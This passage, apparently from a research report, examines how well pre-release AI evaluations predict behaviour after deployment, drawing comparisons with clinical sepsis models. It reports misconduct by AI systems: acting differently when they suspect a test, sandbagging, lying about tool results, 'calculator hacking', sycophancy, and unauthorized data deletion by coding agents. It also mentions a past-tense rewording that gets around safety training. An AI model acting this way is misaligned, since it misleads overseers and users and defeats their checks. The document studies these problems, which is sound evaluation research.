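The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. The projects and the human fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task in at least some cases. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't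 ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from a later version of the software.

This proves exposure but doesn't show how much it raised the scores. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the increase. They flagged a task if the project appeared to be in a model's training data and the human fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. Then they recalculated the scores without the flagged tasks. The pass rate fell by 42.5% of its original value for 2023 models but by 5.2% for 2025 models. On bugs that take a person one to four hours, all ten leading entries lost between 20% and 29%.

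Contamination is certain here, but its effect on recent models' scores may be small. The top entry solved 78.8% of all the tasks and 74.7% of the 174 unflagged ones, but the unflagged set contains a larger share of hard tasks. Giving each difficulty level its original weight raises the second figure to about 77.6%, so most of the drop comes from the mix of tasks, much as a change in patient mix can lower an AUROC. On the one-to-four-hour bugs, the same entry solved 9 of 25 unflagged tasks and 10 of 17 flagged ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other nine entries show the same pattern, but they attempted the same few bugs.

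### Cues that reveal a test

A model can also recognize a test, perhaps because the scenario is implausible or a question is phrased like an exam. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish tests from real use. They treat a model's propensity to consider whether it is in a test, and to act on its conclusion, as separate and harder to measure. The result is still valid if a model can recognize a test but behaves as it would in real use.

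If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the error can go in either direction. It may behave well because it is being observed, which makes it look safer than it is, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use information about the test to cheat. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

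Leading models can tell tests from real use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that a model may be responding to a prompt's format without recognising a test. The results would still be misleading if real prompts have a different format.

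### Prompts unlike those of real users

According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), developers usually test on prompts written by hand, generated with software, or picked from real conversations because an earlier model misbehaved on them. None of these is a random sample of what users type, so the measured failure rate depends on how the developer chose the prompts, just as positive predictive value depends on how common a disease is.

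Selection can distort ability tests too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger ones. Small changes in wording matter as well. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

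Users also send similar requests many times, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks underestimate intermittent failures. This argument is only partly convincing. If a model fails one time in 100 on every prompt, a benchmark that tries each of 10,000 prompts once will record about 100 failures, which is the right rate. But the benchmark can't distinguish this model from one that always fails on 100 of the prompts and never on the rest, and the developer would need to fix the two models differently.

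### Tools, standing instructions and teams of agents

A released model runs inside other software, which may give it a search engine or a code interpreter, and a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message). A difference between the test setup and the product is therefore a form of infrastructure shift.

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, separated the effect of the mismatch in the surrounding software from that of the change in prompts, almost the same way the Michigan team did for its infection model. They took real ChatGPT conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in use, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. After GPT-5.4's release, they did the same with conversations from its users. The difference between the two simulated failure rates measures the effect of the change in prompts. The difference between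 the second simulated rate and the real one measures the effect of the software mismatch.

The software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Both sets of conversations came from ChatGPT users only a few months apart, so this result doesn't show that prompts seldom matter. A developer who releases a model to a new kind of customer should expect a bigger change in prompts.

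Giving a model tools can also reveal behaviour that chat tests miss. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models committed no violations when they could only chat, but committed some when they could take actions. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the violation rates are higher than they would be in routine use.

#### A single agent in the test and a team in use

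Customers may also run several copies of a model together when its developer tested only one copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

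The test measured which goal the agents gave up, because nobody could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people, which would catch no more than half of the cases.

Programs written by teams of agents missed more patients than those written by a single agent. The team's sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop in the safety score, at 3 points, while the other four models lost 12 to 17. So a developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent,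 or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients and fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, though the explanation was weaker for the recommender. Making one programmer responsible for overall safety and adding a written safety specification removed most of the difference.

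The study is limited because it covers only Claude models and because a team that stays within its budget is also following instructions. It is good evidence that the arrangement of agents matters, but the 59-point drop came from a task with a built-in conflict, so it is not an estimate for ordinary projects.

### What a benchmark really measures

The measured accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model depended on how researchers defined sepsis. Benchmarks raise a similar question of construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

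Benchmark errors can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered tasks that a strong model struggled with.

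*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found an error in the other direction. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. They rejected many that had passed the automated tests, some for poor style and others because they did not fix the bug.

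The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had adopted, so METR scaled the results to that figure. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to criticism, so the result is poor evidence of what current models can do. It is better evidence that code can pass the tests without being good enough to use, just as a patient can be billed for sepsis without having it.

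### Users and developers who adapt

Hospital alerts change the outcomes by which people later judge them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that users of general AI systems also change their behaviour in response to the output, and that developers can engineer their products to do well on a benchmark. They compare such engineering to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A developer can also fit a product to a benchmark without intending to deceive, by keeping whichever version of a model scores best.

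SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, may be an example. Its best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company stopped recommending it. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and models may have guessed or remembered the requirements of others. Nobody has measured how much of the rise came from developers' tuning.

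The outcome can also shift. METR warns that maintainers may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. But feedback has the weakest evidence of all these causes. In the one relevant check, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of a conversation instead of one, and their forecasts did not noticeably improve. That check covers adaptation within a single conversation, not over months of use.

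### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A sepsis alert performs one task, so a hospital can define a correct answer and count errors. A general system may be used for tasks as different as drafting contracts and debugging programs. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that such a system will almost certainly meet combinations of demands that nobody tested, and that an overall score gives little idea of where it will fail. At best, testers can report a separate performance gap for each use, not a single one for the whole system.

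A general AI system can change its behaviour when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a hospital's risk formula gives the same score whether or not anyone is evaluating it. The clinical literature on leakage and shift offers no remedy for this.

General AI models are also replaced faster than clinical algorithms. Williams and colleagues studied four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, a shorter period than Michigan's single silent run. By the time a thorough follow-up of one model is complete, most users may have moved on to another. Frequent releases partly make up for this by giving a developer many chances to compare forecasts with outcomes. The developer can also give a new model an old conversation to see what it would have said, whereas a hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment.

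Then there is the problem of rare harm. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) imagines a model that is likely to comply with a dangerous request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about 100. Even a perfect test result says less than it seems to. If a random sample of *n* prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly

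3 / *n*

For a million prompts, that is three failures per million, which still allows 30,000 failures over ten billion uses. Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Lin, Guo and colleagues note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that showing a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

A crash or a death in hospital leaves a record, but nobody keeps a register of people who picked up a false belief from a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues describe some AI harms as diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Developers can count incident reports, but Lin and colleagues warn that these counts do not measure risk unless one also knows how much the system was used and under what conditions. For harms of this kind, even a perfect study after release might have no outcome to compare with the test.

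### Stress tests and forecasts

Many evaluators would object that much of this criticism misses the purpose of their tests. A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, looks for the worst behaviour it can provoke. On this view, the failure rate in such a test need not match the rate in ordinary use.

The objection holds for claims that a model can do something. If a red team gets a model to write working malware even once, and the model didn't just repeat code from its training data, then it can write malware, however unusual the prompt. The developer can fix the weakness without knowing how often users would have found it. Stress tests are also the only practical option for harms that are too rare and too severe to wait until their rate can be measured.

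A failed attack shows only that a particular team did not succeed with the tools and time it had. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's results depend on who is in it, how many rounds of attack it gets and what access it has to the system, and that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. A failed attack is even weaker evidence of low risk if the model underperforms on purpose.

The objection also does not justify claims about how often models fail, including the common claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 resembles a stress test, and that two models fail at these invented rates.

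| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on stress-test prompts | 10% | 20% |
| Failures on ordinary prompts | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Failures per 100,000 real conversations | 21 | 12 |

Model A does better on the stress test, but model B fails little more than half as often in use. Model A might still be the better one to release if the failures under stress involve helping with a weapon and the ordinary ones are rude replies, because model A would then fail seriously once per 100,000 conversations and model B twice. To make that judgement, a developer needs both kinds of test and a view of how many rude replies would be as bad as one dangerous answer.

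## How well pre-release tests have predicted the behaviour of released AI systems

Checking whether a pre-release test predicts a system's behaviour requires recording a forecast and then measuring the same behaviour in use. Researchers at OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Other, less direct studies compare a model's test scores with what people achieved using it, or compare one set of test scores with another.

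### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations at randomly chosen user messages and have the unreleased model answer each one. Automated graders running on GPT-5 check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check a sample of its real replies.

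As in a silent deployment, no user sees the simulated replies. However, the new model is run on past conversations, so the forecast also depends on people using it much as they used the old one.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the team made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. It registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, several weeks after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set.

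Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first uses hard prompts, real prompts that had made an earlier model misbehave. OpenAI already used these in its launch decisions, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The second assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

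### How good the forecasts were

The simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Hard prompts exist for nine of the content categories, which gives 27 changes in the real rate across three successive releases. Thirteen of these changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so for seven (54%).

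The hard prompts did so badly partly because no model failed any of the ones about extremism. The test therefore predicted no change in all three extremism cases, while the real rate changed by factors of between 2.5 and 18. Where the hard prompts did predict a change, they were right in seven cases out of 10. The simulation still looks better, since the two methods' predictions differed in five of the 13 cases and the simulation was right in all five. But 13 cases is a small sample, and only four of them come from the blind forecast. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

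Predicting the actual rates is harder. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This sounds excellent, but the real rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. A forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would also get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was also about the same, a factor of 1.5 for both. (If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.)

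The team had predicted that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates overall, but its own main test did not support this either.

The table shows some of the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
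| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. It implied that the rate would fall steeply, but the rate tripled. However, the simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had returned.

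Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. They reasonably consider the first group more important, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in the categories that changed most, and nobody knows before release which those will be. A developer mainly needs warning of large increases. Seven of the 20 rates rose by about half or more. The forecasts were higher than GPT-5.2's real rates in four of these seven categories, but by that much only for lying about tools.

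The evidence that the simulation predicted better than the hard prompts is somewhat stronger. The researchers used the three earlier models to convert hard-prompt scores into predicted rates, and the simulation's predictions were closer to the observed rates in six of nine categories. The overall difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). However, the researchers had corrected an error in the hard-prompt figures after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not significantly more accurate than either alternative.

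### Where the errors came from

The team's split of the error between the change in conversations and the test environment works like the Michigan team's for *C. difficile*, but with ratios instead of differences:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / replayed rate) × (replayed rate / real rate)

The replayed rate is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from its own users. The first factor therefore reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the environment.

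Since the first factor was at most 2.5, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Similarly, Michigan's data feed seemed to affect the AUROC more than the passage of a year did.

This is fairly encouraging for the method, because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will type. It is less encouraging for agents, because their tools act on files and services that keep changing, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat its actions on live systems. For about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation and tried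 to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this variation. No simulation can remove the difficulty this creates for forecasting, because a model has no single real-world rate to predict, and the measured rate depends on which weeks the developer chooses.

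### What the study leaves out

The traffic excludes business accounts, outside developers' applications, the Codex coding tool, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Much of the work in which a model could do serious damage happens in the excluded products. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

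The comparison can also hide errors by the graders. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both the simulation and the live traffic, the forecast will match the outcome perfectly, but both will be half the true rate. The agreement therefore shows only that the method predicts what the graders will find. OpenAI had validated the graders separately, but for some categories the graders read the model's private reasoning and would miss any deception it doesn't reveal.

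OpenAI was also assessing itself, on data that nobody else can see. In its favour, the team registered its hypotheses, reported that the main one failed, and corrected a copying error that had made its method look better. Outsiders can run a rougher version of the test on public conversations. When the researchers replayed 100,000 of these from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This version identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

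### Later forecasts by the same method

OpenAI has kept using the simulation, but later releases have added little evidence about its accuracy. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, April 2026), the safety report for that model, gave forecasts and called the method experimental. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) said OpenAI could not fairly check those forecasts against real traffic because it had changed the simulation too much since April.

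In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy. In July, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, was 8.6 in 100,000. A direct comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment, so most of the sixfold drop probably comes from changes in how harassment was measured. Sepsis rates from two hospital audits would be similarly hard to compare if the hospital had redefined sepsis between them.

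The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the typical error from the test environment was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for dishonesty and related faults. This replay tests only the second factor in the equation above.

One of the July forecasts was checked against real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would more often take serious unauthorized actions, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring of internal use found increases of similar size. But some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using a near-final version of the same model, so the simulation was partly forecasting a deployment that had already begun.

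OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts another large change in behaviour during internal coding, this time an improvement. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast is too favourable. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had mentioned a possible test, and the reduction in flagged misbehaviour was about as large. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out an effect from suspicions that the models did not write down.

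Models used to be much less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests than ordinary benchmarks. In the earlier study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost 100% of ordinary benchmark runs. The Astra figures are slightly different because they measure what a model volunteers rather than what it answers when asked, and they come from coding work. Still, they suggest that a developer has to check with each new model whether replayed conversations are still harder to recognise as tests.

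### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Williams and colleagues could make forecasts only for faults they had already named. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing even their bad ideas.

OpenAI later reported that the update had passed its standard pre-release tests and that the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Based on the test results, the update looked like an ordinary improvement, but users noticed the flattery almost immediately after release.

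The trial with real users was prospective and used live conversations with the finished product, so it avoided the problems with old data and artificial prompts. It still failed because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the model's flattery. If so, the company was judging the model partly by something close to what it had trained the model to increase.

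Searching for unfamiliar faults might have helped. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in their simulated replies and found that this would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that was only one fairly common fault, identified in hindsight. Sycophancy is harder to spot because a flattering reply can look fine on its own, and the harm may lie in a pattern of such replies. By August 2025, OpenAI was listing reduced sycophancy among the advances in GPT-5. The 20 categories in the 2026 study include encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but not flattery in general.

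### Chatbots that knew the answer and users who didn't get it

A forecast of a model's replies may also be a poor guide to what people do with them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about a medical problem, imagined having it at home, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

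The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Participants in the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
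| Chatbot names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chatbot alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the chatbot group's.

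The first drop, from about 95% to about 69%, arose in the conversations between participants and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied them later. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

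The second loss was larger, with only about half as many participants naming a relevant condition as had been shown one. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the chatbots' relevant suggestions. Some of the fall is an artefact of the chatbots listing more conditions than participants did, which gave them more chances to include a relevant one.

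Two tests without human participants predicted these results poorly. The team first gave the chatbots 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The chatbots mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the benchmark while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The team then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied less, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

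This last result does not count against deployment simulation, which replays the incomplete messages that real people wrote. However, Williams and colleagues grade only the next reply, so their method could detect that a chatbot had failed to ask about a missing symptom but not that the user had ignored good advice.

None of the participants in the experiment was ill, and someone with a terrible headache may describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The three chatbots are also old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out details. The result is still good evidence that exam scores poorly predict how well the public will do with a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of how badly people would do today.

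### Programmers who were slower than they thought

METR's trial of programmers is a similar case, with an outcome that is easier to measure. Both the participants and outside experts expected AI tools to save time. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (Dubach, *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*). The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

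For a task that would take an hour without AI, that means spending about 71 minutes and remembering it as about 50. This gap can mislead companies, which often judge whether a released tool works by asking its users.

The trial did not test a formal pre-release forecast, and it measured something different from coding benchmarks, which score whether a model can complete a well-defined task by itself. The developers were working on code they already knew well, and they may have spent more time instructing the tool and checking its output than it saved them.

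The data come from February to June 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current tools. METR tried to update it with a larger experiment that began in August 2025, but now considers the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). The main reason is that many more developers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from the tools, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small.

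Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, with only very weak evidence for how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% from the new data, and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers can tell to some extent which tasks suit AI, even though they misjudged its overall effect. TFD's figure of 25% for the developer who gained most is probably too high, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance. Bowley (2026) warns in *METR’s developer productivity research* that METR did not find an 18% speedup, although that figure has circulated as its new result.

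METR's difficulty will probably recur, because a randomized trial needs people willing to go without the tool, and they become hard to find once the tool is popular.

### Whether the best-scoring agent stays the best

A buyer choosing between agents may need to know only which one will perform best in use, not exactly how well each will perform. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agent with the best test score is often not the best in use, and proposes ranking agents by how well their results carry over to new tasks.

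Their main evidence is a 2025 competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance tasks, such as diagnosing faults in chillers and pumps. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organizers then ran a hidden evaluation. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the public and hidden rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

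| Part of the competition | Entries compared | Rank correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 20 | 0.69 | 11.3 points lower on hidden tasks |
| Carrying it out | 13 | −0.13 | – |

The second correlation is more striking, but with 13 entries the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so it establishes very little. The planning result is more solid. The public ranking was a useful guide, although the public scores overstated how well the agents would do. The ranking might have been a better guide with fewer ties, since the 20 entries shared only eight different scores.

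Other results suggest why a ranking might not transfer. In one maintenance benchmark that Patel and colleagues cite, agents passed 84% of the tasks on bearings but only 43% of similar tasks on motors. Rewording the requests as vaguely as a real operator would cut the pass rate from 81% to 49%.

The proposed ranking starts from an agent's average score and subtracts penalties for inconsistency:

score = *α* × average − *β* × (variation in rank across new conditions) − *γ* × (spread of scores across tasks)

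The new conditions include tasks held back from the benchmark, a type of equipment that the agent's ranking did not cover, and reworded versions of the same request. The researchers would choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ* so that the ranking on some tasks best predicts the ranking on others, but they have not yet done so.

The idea is sensible, but the name is slightly misleading, because predictive validity is a property of a test and can be calculated only across many agents. The formula scores each agent on how good and consistent it is. A buyer might reasonably want that score anyway. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system that fails on recognizable kinds of task is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can plan around the failures. However, the formula would penalize an agent that is excellent on bearings and hopeless on motors, even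 though it would be a good purchase for somebody who has only bearings.

Patel and colleagues also set conditions under which they would give up their position. One is that rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks correlate at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three kinds of new condition. Even if their position holds, all of these comparisons are between sets of test tasks. They have no data yet on whether a higher-ranked agent causes fewer false alarms in a real plant, or how often operators there would have to overrule it.

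## Study designs that test a prediction before relying on it

A study can reveal a cause of failure only if that cause is present in the study. Old records can't show how a late blood result affects a live score, and a silent deployment can't show how doctors respond to alerts, because the alerts are hidden from them. Hospitals and AI developers therefore have to choose a design that can reveal the failure they are worried about, and most will need more than one design.

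### Seven designs compared

| Design | Clinical tool | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on later data | Score patients from after the training period | Set tasks written after the training data ends |
| Silent deployment | Score current patients and hide the output | Answer real requests without sending the replies |
| Forecast frozen before release | Record the expected PPV and number of alerts | Record the expected rate of each fault |
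| Staged release | Start with one ward | Start with a small share of users |
| Randomized or stepped introduction | Choose at random which wards get the tool, or get it first | Choose at random which users or offices get the system, or get it first |
| Randomly withheld output | Hide the score for a few random patients after adoption | Keep a few random users on the old system |
| Monitoring after release | Compare predictions with outcomes | Grade samples of replies and collect incident reports |

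The designs differ in what they can reveal and what they cost.

| Design | Causes it can expose | Cost and delay | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on later data | Changed patients, practice or tasks; memorized answers | Low; days or weeks once the data exist | Privacy |
| Silent deployment | The same, plus late or missing live data | Moderate; weeks to a year | Nobody acts on correct warnings |
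| Forecast frozen before release | Whatever the follow-up can expose | Almost free, but the outcomes take time | None of its own |
| Staged release | Common faults and unexpected kinds of use | Low; days to months | The first users bear the risk |
| Randomized or stepped introduction | Accurate output that does not help anyone | High; months to years | Some people wait for a tool that may work |
| Randomly withheld output | Workflow feedback and gradual decline | Moderate; continuous | Some people go without a tool that others rely on |
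| Monitoring after release | Later changes and faults nobody tested for | Continuous staff time | Harm may come before anyone notices |

Freezing a forecast means recording it before the outcomes exist, in a place where nobody can change it later. This produces no data, so a developer has to combine it with another design. OpenAI's deployment simulation is the largest example. A hospital could write a one-page forecast that states the PPV and the number of daily alerts it expects in the first three months, along with the PPV at which it would switch the tool off.

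The forecast should also specify how the tool's performance will be measured. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides used the same data, but nobody had agreed in advance which measure of fairness the tool had to meet.

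#### Releasing in stages or in random order

A staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before somebody notices it. Suppose a chatbot will send ten million replies a day at full release, and its developer starts with 1% of users. A fault that affects 30 in 100,000 replies will occur about 30 times on the first day. A fault that affects one reply in a million will occur about once in ten days, so a first stage that lasts a week has about an even chance of missing it.

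The first users in a staged release should be a random sample, because people who sign up for early access probably use the system differently from everyone else. The developer also has to decide what would stop the release. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small share of users and went ahead partly because they seemed to like it. Staging helps only if the developer can withdraw the system, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model itself.

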